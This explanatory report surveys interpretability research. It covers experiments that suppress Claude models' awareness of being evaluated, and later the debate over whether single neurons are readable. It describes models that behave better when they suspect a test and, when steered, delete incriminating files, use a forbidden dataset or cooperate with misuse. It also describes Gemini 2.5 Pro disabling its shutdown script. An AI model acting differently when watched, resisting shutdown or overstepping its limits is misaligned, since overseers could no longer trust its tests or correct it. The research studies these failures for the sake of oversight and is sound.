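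Results on other tests varied. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned being tested and never misbehaved. Steering produced one or a few misaligned actions, compared with over 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test only 10 per cent of the time, and steering never made it misbehave. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and with some directions it did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

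### What the 8 per cent measures

The experiment doesn't show that the tests had hidden a true misbehaviour rate of 8 per cent in Sonnet 4.5. That figure is the highest that any of 14 directions produced, at strengths the team had adjusted by trial and error to get the largest effect without making the model incoherent. With 100 scenarios, a result of 8 per cent is also compatible with an underlying rate from about 4 to 15 per cent. The honeypots are still invented scenarios, so even if the model took them for real, its behaviour would not establish how often it misbehaves in real use.

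We also don't know exactly what the steering removed. Anthropic can't rule out that some of the directions combine evaluation awareness with something like ethical restraint, though neither the prompts nor the features' labels mention good or bad behaviour. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the steered model deleted them without discussion, which is unusual for a misbehaving model. The researchers suggest that steering might have put the model into a state where it takes whatever actions are available, or might have impaired its reasoning.

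Suppressing the feature for false or suspicious content may also affect more than the model's ability to spot tests, because a model needs suspicion for other tasks, such as recognising a fraudulent email. In one longer scenario, an automated auditor gave Sonnet 4.5 a dataset marked "Do Not Use" and told it that the most accurate system would be deployed. The model normally refused to use the dataset, but with the feature suppressed, it did so and wrote that it was violating the policy. Perhaps it no longer suspected a test. But it may have lost a more general sense that something was wrong, which could make it behave worse in real use too. The change therefore doesn't show that the model had behaved well only because it suspected it was being watched.

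Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering. In 1,000 replies from an early version of the model, four of the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance among the replies that didn't mention a test, a result the researchers call quite weak. They conclude that evaluation awareness accounts for only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models, and they found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not pursue goals of its own.

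Even with these limits, the steering experiment gave Anthropic a reason to think that evaluation awareness was a real problem on some of its tests and a smaller one on others. More honeypots would not have revealed this. By the $3/n$ rule, no failures in 100 scenarios puts the failure rate below about 3 per cent, but only for scenarios that the model recognises as tests as easily as these. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, likewise could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness.

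### Later system cards

The problem was still present when Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. The company withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model so often recognised them as tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real extreme situations.

Anthropic found that suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests indicate. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case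 it would also do this with real users. The result fits both readings, which have opposite implications for safety.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports similar results. Steering the model to suppress its awareness of being evaluated increased its cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The steered model still did better than two earlier models without steering. Internal methods indicated awareness in about 29 per cent of audit scenarios. The summary treats behaviour in the remaining 71 per cent as more reliable, which is reasonable only if the internal methods rarely miss awareness.

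Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, was harder to interpret. Fewer than 1 per cent of its transcripts in the main behavioural audit mentioned evaluation. According to AllThings.How, suppressing its internal representations of being tested nevertheless increased deceptive behaviour more than in previous models, and Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding before release. Evaluation awareness would have seemed a minor issue from the model's own remarks alone.

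In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 often showed awareness of being evaluated but did not always say so. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did. By July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had placed its analyses of the model's internals in a part called "Reliability of this assessment".

Researchers usually check an explanation of a model's internals against its behaviour, as Wang and colleagues did with their account of a circuit in GPT-2. Anthropic does the reverse when it uses a model's internals to check whether its behavioural tests are trustworthy, so someone also has to check the methods used to study the internals.

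### Scoring a method on planted flaws

The direct check for Sonnet 4.5 would be to compare the steered model's behaviour with what the ordinary model does when it faces such temptations for real. If Anthropic could observe the ordinary model in those situations, it wouldn't need the steering. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty in their list of open questions, where they write that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough, because they also need to see it act in a fully realistic setting.

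The usual substitute is a model organism. The company could train a copy of its chatbot to be candid when it notices signs of a test and to flatter users otherwise. The staff would know the flattery was there because they had trained it in, so they could steer the copy away from evaluation awareness and see whether the flattery appeared. The researcher Tim Hua describes a project of this kind, similar to Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, using model organisms that act differently in evaluations. If the steering worked on enough model organisms, the staff would use it on the real chatbot and trust the result.

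This assumes that the method detects natural flaws about as often as planted ones:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{natural flaw}) \approx P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{planted flaw}).$$

Only the right-hand side can be measured. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its chatbot has the flaw. Its method catches 90 per cent of planted flaws and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound models. If the method raises no alarm, the staff cannot tell from that result whether the assumption holds. If it does hold, and the method works equally well on natural flaws, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1.2 per cent. If the method catches only 30 per cent of natural flaws, the chance falls only to 7.6 per cent, and the company has learned very little.

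Planting a flaw can leave readable traces in a model and damage it, and both are reasons to doubt the assumption. Researchers can also plant only flaws they have thought of, so a method might do well on those and miss flaws nobody imagined. And a model that developed a hidden goal over months of training might represent it quite differently from one that learned a goal from 40,000 invented documents.

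Direct evidence on transfer is scarce and mostly discouraging. The tools that failed in the CHIVE test had all worked in auditing games. But CHIVE tests whether a tool can find what caused a visible behaviour, whereas an auditing game tests whether it can find what a model is hiding, so CHIVE is an imperfect test of transfer. In the experiments by Wang, Bau and Wallace, a tool's success varied even among model organisms. If results don't transfer reliably between model organisms, reliable transfer to natural models would be surprising.

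A failure on model organisms is therefore more informative than a success. If a method can't find flaws that researchers planted, there is little reason to trust it on subtler ones, but a method that finds every planted flaw may still miss natural ones. Developers could get somewhat better evidence by testing a new method on old models whose flaws came to light only after release, if the people using it didn't know what those flaws were. This would still test the method only on flaws that somebody had noticed.

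### Nanda on the isolated demand for rigour

Many people have concluded from cases like the two identical models that interpretability is the way to make powerful AI systems reliably safe. They argue that a deceptive system can tell its testers whatever they want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Neel Nanda used to accept this argument, but in a 2025 essay he called it an isolated demand for rigour, meaning that its supporters hold behavioural tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability.

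He thinks neither approach will reach high reliability on systems far more intelligent than people without a breakthrough. His main reasons apply to interpretability as a whole, not just to current tools. Researchers have no list of a model's true features to measure their progress against. Besides some tidy structure, models seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. Above all, proving that something is absent is very hard. If researchers understand 99 per cent of a model and find no deception, there could still be deception in the last 1 per cent, and nobody knows what percentage would be enough.

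Nanda tentatively suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. Model organisms can't establish anything close to that, because each flawed model counts as one trial, however many prompts the testers run on it. By the $3/n$ rule, a method that caught the flaw in all 56 AuditBench models could still miss up to about one flawed model in 20. To lower that bound to one in 1,000, the method would have to catch the flaw in 3,000 models in a row, all of them similar to the natural models that matter.

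He also thinks that people underestimate behavioural methods. Testers can read a model's written reasoning, put the same question to many copies and look for inconsistencies, or edit the reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that it isn't in a test. Editing the reasoning would be a natural baseline for the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5, because it is meant to change the same belief and doesn't require finding a steering direction. It could fail if the model noticed the edit, or if the model recognised the test without saying so in its written reasoning.

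Nanda still sees interpretability as one useful layer of defence among several, even if it is less accurate than the others, provided that it catches some dangerous models they miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and an internal method misses 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, only 14 per cent of dangerous models escape both. If the internal method catches only models that the tests already catch, 20 per cent still escape and the money spent on it is wasted. Researchers can also measure whether the errors are independent only on models with known flaws.

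Defenders of internal methods can accept nearly all of this and still think the two approaches fail in different ways. Better scoring of the outputs won't help behavioural tests of the two identical models, because the decisive inputs aren't available. Internal methods fail because they are inaccurate, which researchers may be able to improve. This is a good reason to work on them, but it doesn't make their present results more trustworthy. Nanda himself proposes using steering to change whether a model thinks it is being evaluated, so he and Marks largely agree on that application.

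### Who would believe internal evidence

An internal method might detect a dangerous model that has never misbehaved, but Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), doubts that this would persuade enough people to do anything costly about it. He imagines a tool that reads a model's knowledge and indicates that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. People examine the action and can't see what is wrong with it, even after hearing an explanation. Greenblatt thinks they would not withdraw the model, even if the tool had strong theoretical and experimental support, and that they would need evidence based at least partly on behaviour they can understand for themselves.

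Others are more hopeful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that the debate about deceptive AI is so polarised partly because nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts, which implies that interpretability could supply the missing proof. One reader of Greenblatt's essay compared internal evidence to an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors sometimes treat a patient who has no outward symptoms because of an abnormal recording. But they trust the recording because earlier patients with similar ones later developed symptoms. To trust internal signals in AI models the same way, researchers would first have to collect cases in which such a signal came before visible misbehaviour.

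Another reader objected that hardly anyone plans to rely on internal evidence alone. If a deception probe fired, researchers would investigate until they either found an input on which the model misbehaves or decided it was a false alarm. Greenblatt agrees that this is one of the best uses of internal methods, but he warns against searching too hard, because enough optimisation can make almost any model look bad. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is vulnerable to this criticism because the team tried 14 directions and tuned their strength. A sceptic could say that the researchers made the model delete the files. The random controls address this objection, but a politician or a judge may find them harder to follow than an email in which an unmodified model threatens somebody.

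Greenblatt's claim is about persuading others, and he thinks that internal evidence can still guide people who understand it. If a company's staff believe that their model is probably misaligned, they can watch it more closely and give it less access to important systems, whatever the public thinks. They can also use the detector to study which kinds of training remove the problem. (Training directly against a detector is riskier, since the model may learn to evade it.)

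These measures need less evidence because they cost less. If an action costs $c$ and prevents a loss of $H$, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above $c/H$. Suppose the company would lose £200,000 if its chatbot flattered paying customers. Extra monitoring at £5,000 is worth buying if the probability of that loss is above 2.5 per cent, assuming the monitoring prevents all of it. Withdrawing the chatbot at a cost of £100,000 is worthwhile only if the probability is above 50 per cent. Evidence from an internal method of doubtful accuracy could easily justify the monitoring but would seldom justify the withdrawal.

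Anthropic's use of its results fits this pattern. After the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, it released the model and called for more realistic tests. It also released Opus 4.7 with the question about deception still open. Outsiders can't tell whether stronger internal evidence would have stopped either release. Greenblatt suggests that companies could commit in advance, possibly through a legally binding contract, to a particular response if a detector gives a particular result. They would then have to agree on how reliable the detector is before they knew whether its result suited them.

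## The case for interpretability as a science

So far, this report has considered people who want an explanation to help them make a decision, such as whether to launch a chatbot or withdraw it. The sceptical argument assumes that people want to know what the model does. Somebody who is simply curious about how the chatbot works wants to know how it produces the flattery, and she can't learn that from 1,000 replies about cafés.

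If the goal is understanding, the effort spent validating an explanation is an ordinary part of doing science. A harbour master can predict high tide from old records without knowing anything about gravity. Astronomers still have reason to check a theory of the tides against those records, because they want to know why tides happen. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), an essay on the field's prospects, makes a similar comparison with steam engines, which people used long before they understood them. Attempts to explain the engines eventually led to thermodynamics.

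Treating interpretability as a science answers the complaint that validation is redundant, but it doesn't solve the other problems. A scientist needs her explanation to be true, so the 45,543 interpretations of one small XOR network are a bigger problem for her than for someone who only wants to control the network. Cost still matters when someone has to choose which research to fund. And Leo Gao, who makes the best-known recent case for full understanding, defends it partly because he expects it to be useful later.

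### Gao's debugger

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives two reasons to pursue understanding even though less ambitious work offers more immediate value. The first is that understanding makes it much easier to find out what is going on. A programmer whose program gives a wrong total can print a few intermediate values, guess at the cause, and try again, but each run gives her only a little information, which may be misleading. With a debugger, which pauses the program and displays its variables, she can see at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks that understanding a model would help in the same way, especially when the model's behaviour hardly distinguishes between hypotheses, for example about whether it is secretly scheming against researchers.

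The debugger analogy shows how useful a finished science of interpretability would be. A programmer doesn't have to validate her debugger, because it shows the actual values of variables she named herself, but an interpretability researcher has to guess what a model's variables represent. In the CHIVE experiments, current tools produced a lot of text about a model's activations but didn't improve anyone's predictions.

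Gao's second reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's, so researchers should prefer knowledge that carries over. He compares methods that work for unknown reasons to fixing broken software by toggling settings that sound relevant. Suppose the company stops its chatbot's flattery by adding a sentence to its instructions. Unless the staff know which mechanism the sentence acts on, they can't check whether the next version still has that mechanism, or predict whether the sentence will still work. Gao believes many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that the people using them are hoping they last long enough.

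Whether knowledge of mechanisms carries over is an open question. Gao's clearest circuits come from small models that his team trained to be readable. He calls for an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, partly because studying it would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Even GPT-2 is far less capable than current chatbots. Gao acknowledges that full understanding might not be possible, but defends the work as a big gamble that would bring large benefits if it succeeded.

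A reader of the essay added that many practical safety methods find an internal signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, which rewards the model for hiding the signal. The reader expects this to limit how useful such methods can become. Researchers who understood what causes the behaviour could correct the cause instead.

### Whether full understanding is attainable

Another reader doubted that the goal makes sense. If full understanding means that some person can answer any question about a model, it is out of reach, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold. Perhaps the person only needs to look up the details relevant to each question. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires all the details. They could settle for good arguments that fall short of proof, but models make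 even this difficult, because some components compensate when researchers delete others, as GPT-2's backup heads did. And at that point, the reader asked, why call the project ambitious and not pragmatic? (The same reader likes most of the ambitious research and wants it to continue alongside other work.)

Gao's essay already contained a partial answer. He has no precise definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it with tests that nobody is close to passing. He notes that AI companies have made very rapid progress without an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. When researchers find flaws in a test, they can replace it with a stricter one. But nobody wants to publish a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones only because its test was harder,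 so Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

Measurable progress doesn't guarantee complete understanding, so the objection still applies to anyone who promises it. But it matters less to science than to safety. Physiologists know a great deal about the heart without being able to account for every cell in it, whereas a regulator who wants proof that a model contains no hidden deception needs the details that a partial explanation leaves out.

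### Standards for a science without a scoreboard

Lee and colleagues propose three standards for claims about a model's internals. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some targeted test could show it to be wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that repeated attempts identify the same mechanism and the interpretation still holds on inputs unlike the original ones. It should also be predictive, meaning that it implies something about cases nobody has examined.

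"The Paradox of Practical Interpretability" illustrates prediction with its earlier example of a translation model, this time supposing that no researcher has ever thought of gender bias. Somebody who found the model's features for profession and gender entangled could predict that it would mistranslate sentences about female doctors, and write some to check. She could do this even if the training data contained no female doctors.

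Their verdicts on four families of methods are as follows.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Attention maps show which words a model draws on most as it processes a text. Lee and colleagues cite Leavitt and Morcos, who argued that such visualizations help researchers build intuitions but often don't yield falsifiable claims. A concept bottleneck model must base its predictions on concepts defined by experts, such as visible signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. Experts can correct a wrong concept and see whether the prediction improves, so the claims are easy to test, but the concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks. SAEs fail on reproducibility partly because the features they find depend on their training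 data.

These verdicts are judgements, and the one on probes seems generous. A probe trained on affirmative sentences to recognise true statements failed on negated ones, which is a failure of reproducibility as Lee and colleagues define it. They also warn that falsifiability and reproducibility aren't enough. In the doctor example, both readings of the neuron meet those two standards, and researchers can choose between them only by testing what each predicts about new sentences.

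The researcher Zach Furman argues that interpretability needs explicit standards more than the rest of machine learning does. Most machine learning researchers can work quickly and with weak statistics because public benchmarks expose their bad ideas. No benchmark measures whether researchers understand a network's internals, so mistakes persist when interpretability researchers work the same way. Furman lists saliency maps, studies of single neurons, and SAEs as methods that became popular through hype and stalled when later work found that much of the insight was noise or held only in selected cases, though he admits this is a bit harsh.

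Furman suggests borrowing norms from mature natural sciences such as physics or neuroscience, as a sensible default that others may dispute. He advises researchers to ask, before they publish, where they could be fooling themselves and which test would expose it. Neuroscience is an awkward example to follow, since its standard methods produced the misleading accounts of the microprocessor that he cites as a warning. People could recognize those mistakes because they already knew how the microprocessor worked.

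One reader therefore proposed testing interpretability methods on models with known algorithms. The reply was that a model trained realistically may not learn the expected algorithm, while a model forced to learn it may not resemble a normal one. Another reader summed up the sceptical argument by objecting that people can already predict what networks do by running them. This objection mistakes the role of prediction in a science. An astronomer predicts the tides to find out whether her theory is right, so she can test it on a tide that anyone could have looked up.

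### Solving a problem that nobody else can solve

Sam Marks agrees that researchers fool themselves, but he recommends a different safeguard. He worries that some insights are illusory. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps of an untrained network, with random weights, could look as convincing as maps of a trained one. Marks also worries about insights that are true but unimportant, and imagines someone discovering that a rounding error makes GPT-2's internal representation of the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times larger than it should be.

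His remedy is for researchers to use their insight to solve a problem better than anyone can without it. The goal must not refer to interpretability, so "make this model more honest" qualifies and "find the circuit for honesty" doesn't. The problem can be artificial, as long as the competing methods receive the same information and the researchers compare their method with the best of them.

Marks has applied this standard to his own work. His SHIFT method, which removed gender from a classifier of professions, looked like a clear success. He later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well. Until somebody finds a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds, he says, he will worry that SHIFT is only a fancy way of deleting words.

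A calculation with invented figures shows how much this kind of evidence is worth. Suppose 30 per cent of the insights in a field are real. A real insight beats every baseline on some practical task 20 per cent of the time, and an illusory one does so 2 per cent of the time, by luck or because the baselines were weak. After a win, the probability that the insight is real is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.02} \approx 0.81.$$

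A loss lowers the probability that an insight is real only from 30 per cent to 26, so it is weak evidence against the insight. A win is still good evidence, which is all Marks needs, because he recommends such demonstrations as a neglected form of validation that more researchers should try, not as a condition for all research. Requiring a win would mean rejecting four out of five real insights.

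A method can also be useful without giving true explanations. Martin Wattenberg, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Marks that some researchers had used saliency maps to notice that the correct labels were written inside their images. Marks hadn't looked into this case in detail. If the account is accurate, a method that failed a basic check still led to a real discovery, which the researchers could confirm by looking at the images.

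Marks's talk on the subject ended with imaginary conversations in which Claude Shannon has to justify information theory to the head of the telephone company AT&T. Marks thinks Shannon's best answer is that the theory solves problems nobody else can. A reader objected that the theory proved useful far outside its original field, and that its elegance was the best early sign of this. The reply was that plenty of elegant mathematics has never been useful.

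### DeepMind's proxy tasks

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. They announced that their team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and would work directly on problems that matter for making AGI go well. Each project has a goal they call a North Star, such as preventing future models from behaving differently when tested. Because those models don't exist yet, the team measures progress on a proxy task, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in a current model. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star.

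They attribute the change partly to their own experience with SAEs. They spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations with a given number of features. They learned little from this about whether SAEs would ever provide a readable account of a model, because nobody could say how much a slightly smaller error mattered. They learned far more from practical tests such as the probing experiments.

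They also try the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems at a computer terminal and had been told it would shut down when it requested the next problem. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied. They stopped there without examining any activations, as proponents of the sceptical argument would have recommended.

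The most contentious part of the essay is the proposal that ambitious research should also be judged by its results on tasks. The proposal is less strict for people whose goal is scientific understanding. They may not need a North Star, but they should still test their insights against something objective, and testing a surprising prediction is enough. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, deleting that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests.

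A proxy task of this kind is an ordinary scientific experiment, and Lee and colleagues could hardly object to it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which models to study. Nanda and colleagues hold research on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard because its findings may be quirks that don't generalise. Gao wants to begin with small models because researchers can check explanations of them more strictly.

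### Judging research by the actions it enables

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that the field mainly lacks criteria for practical success, not methods. They call work actionable if its insights guide decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. They ask how precisely researchers specify the action and how well they have tested it. Their checklist for researchers includes naming the people who could act on a result and beating standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for being insufficiently actionable.

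Orgad and colleagues discuss an objection from the computer scientist David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful actions. They reply that they don't disagree, and that work needn't be actionable immediately. One of their own examples supports Bau. In 2021 and 2022, researchers described the attention heads that carry out induction, the copying of earlier sequences, but had no validated application for the finding. Orgad and colleagues say it later influenced the design of Mamba, a new type of language model published in 2024.

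Another of their examples suggests that understanding a model can itself be the useful result. Researchers who studied the internals of AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any person, extracted new concepts and taught them to grandmasters. Anyone could have watched AlphaZero play, but its moves alone don't explain the ideas behind them.

### What practical scores select for

Nanda and colleagues accept that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. A lie detector that only recognised thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss any model that deceived people strategically. The researchers recommend looking constantly for ways the proxy might diverge from the real goal, and trying the method on different data. This helps, but they can't measure the divergence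 directly, because they use a proxy only where they can't test against the goal itself. Gao concedes that his tests of understanding are open to the same problem.

A practical score can also fail without anyone gaming it, because a method that beats the baselines scores well even if nobody understands why it works. Suppose one team builds a flattery detector with an AUC of 0.99 but doesn't know what it responds to, while another works out how the flattery arises and builds a detector with an AUC of 0.95. A company should buy the first detector. But if funders also always chose the higher score, the field could end up with excellent detectors and no better idea of how models come to flatter people.

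Nanda and colleagues' main example shows why understanding matters even in practice. They praise the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and remark that its key result was an application rather than an advance in understanding. They also write that it revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8 per cent, but the experiment could not establish that. To interpret this figure, the researchers would have to understand what the steering did to the model.

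Jack Lindsey, whose team carried out that work, puts less weight on proxy tasks. Nanda and colleagues say he finds them useful for checking an insight at the end but not much help during the research. The Sonnet experiment began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Optimising for the result would have been a mistake, because a team rewarded for producing misbehaviour could always have produced more. Nanda and colleagues agree that this style has worked unusually well for Lindsey. They credit his team's judgement and its early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

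### Steinhardt's trained interpreters

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Jacob Steinhardt credits the pragmatists with tying their work to models' real behaviour, but says they underestimate how much of a network's computation consists of simple parts combined into complicated ones. The ambitious researchers take this structure seriously, but their approach seems to him very indirect and possibly impossible.

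He proposes training an AI assistant to do the interpreting. Its training task, such as predicting the effect of an intervention, should be one it can't do well without learning something important about the model's insides. The assistant also has to communicate what it has learned in a form people can use. In his team's Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder that sees only that list predicts the model's behaviour or answers questions about it. The system can learn from enormous numbers of examples, because every run of the model supplies activations and an output to predict.

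Steinhardt's proposal gives researchers a measurable goal that more data and computing power should help them reach. It is less clear that anyone would understand the model. He hopes the assistant would, but a person who asks it questions is like the harbour master with much better tide tables, able to predict more without understanding why. The list of concepts could also mislead that person. The natural language autoencoder's false statements helped it reconstruct activations, and a wrongly labelled concept could also help a decoder. Steinhardt suggests rewarding assistants for making claims that people can test, but people would then have to do some of the validation again.

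### The neuron for cats and cars

In October 2026, a dispute about single neurons gave both sides a case to judge. A neuron is a unit in a network's layers whose activation is one number. Interpretability researchers first studied neurons, then largely moved on to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons makes unrelated concepts share neurons. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

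Nick Cammarata, who helped establish that view and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected it on 15 October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He looked again at the familiar grid of images for a single thing they might have in common, and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that it also reacts to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

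By Lee and colleagues' standards, "V shapes" is a better claim than "cats and cars" because it explains the original images and makes predictions about flames and snails that could have been wrong. But a person determined to find a single meaning can usually find one, especially if it can be abstract. Another of Cammarata's neurons, in a language model, tracks the feeling of vindication when something cheap outperforms an expensive rival. That description might name one concept, or it might be a clever sentence that ties several together. A fair control would be to mix examples from two unrelated neurons, show them to the same investigators, and count how often they find a single meaning in the mixture.

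Cammarata's experiments on image models are more persuasive than his rereading of one neuron. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions that varied in size by a factor of 300. If superposition were the right explanation, neurons in the smallest versions should have combined the most unrelated concepts. But he found that they represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars, while a larger network had one for each kind of car. This test could have gone against him, although he also judged what counted as easy to interpret.

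He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that come to detect related patterns as they learn. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

### Ninety per cent of what

The essay's most quoted figure is Cammarata's estimate, from a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90 per cent of the model's neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand another 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

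The shares of neurons reported as readable, 1.7 per cent in 2023 and 90 per cent three years later, are not directly comparable, as thezvi says in a long review of the reactions. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model, with much weaker tools. The criteria also differ, since "has one main job" is not the same test as "interpretable". The units differ too, because a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations are counted as separate poles. If 90 per cent of poles had one job and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one job in only 81 per cent of neurons, and those two jobs might still be unrelated.

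Hindustan Times gives a better comparison. When Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, he judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The model is the same, and the sampling error is only about two percentage points, so chance can't account for the change. But the tools and the definition changed at the same time.

Cammarata explains in a footnote that the number depends heavily on how weak an activation researchers count and on what they regard as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", and his tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. He regards the score as a rough guide that nobody should optimise or rely on too much.

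### Nanda's objections

IBTimes UK reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the neurons in the essay's examples still seem to him to have more than one meaning.

His other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee because neurons act in combination. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks, so knowing what each neuron means may not reveal what the model is doing. Cammarata responds that explanations constrain one another, as the answers in a crossword do, so the work should get easier as researchers fill in the map. His most optimistic conclusion, which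 he labels highly speculative, is that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

Some OpenAI employees called the essay historic, while interpretability researchers, reportedly including Gao, were much less enthusiastic. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to give more weight to the experiments than to the praise, though it doesn't make the praise insincere.

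### The technical paper and an outside check

The technical paper that Cammarata had promised appeared on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they deleted the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so most of what neurons contribute comes from a small number of strong activations. (This is an average, which could conceal serious damage on a few inputs.)

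They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested, and checked the descriptions in several ways. A model that read a description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles those passages. A harder test was to write new text, using only the description, that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The team report success with this too, which would be difficult if the description were badly wrong.

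In another test, they deleted a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. The test is close to the one Gao proposes for features. Replacing all the neurons at once would be a much harder test, because the errors could accumulate.

The paper's claims are more modest than the essay's. Tigges and colleagues say that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, but they accept that some have several unrelated roles. The basic idea isn't new either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026), which Steinhardt co-wrote, had already reported that researchers can describe a model's computations with about as few neurons as SAE features.

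Shone and Dunlap (2026), who work outside Goodfire, have since found something similar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

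*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published the same day in November, examines whether neurons are useful. Neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

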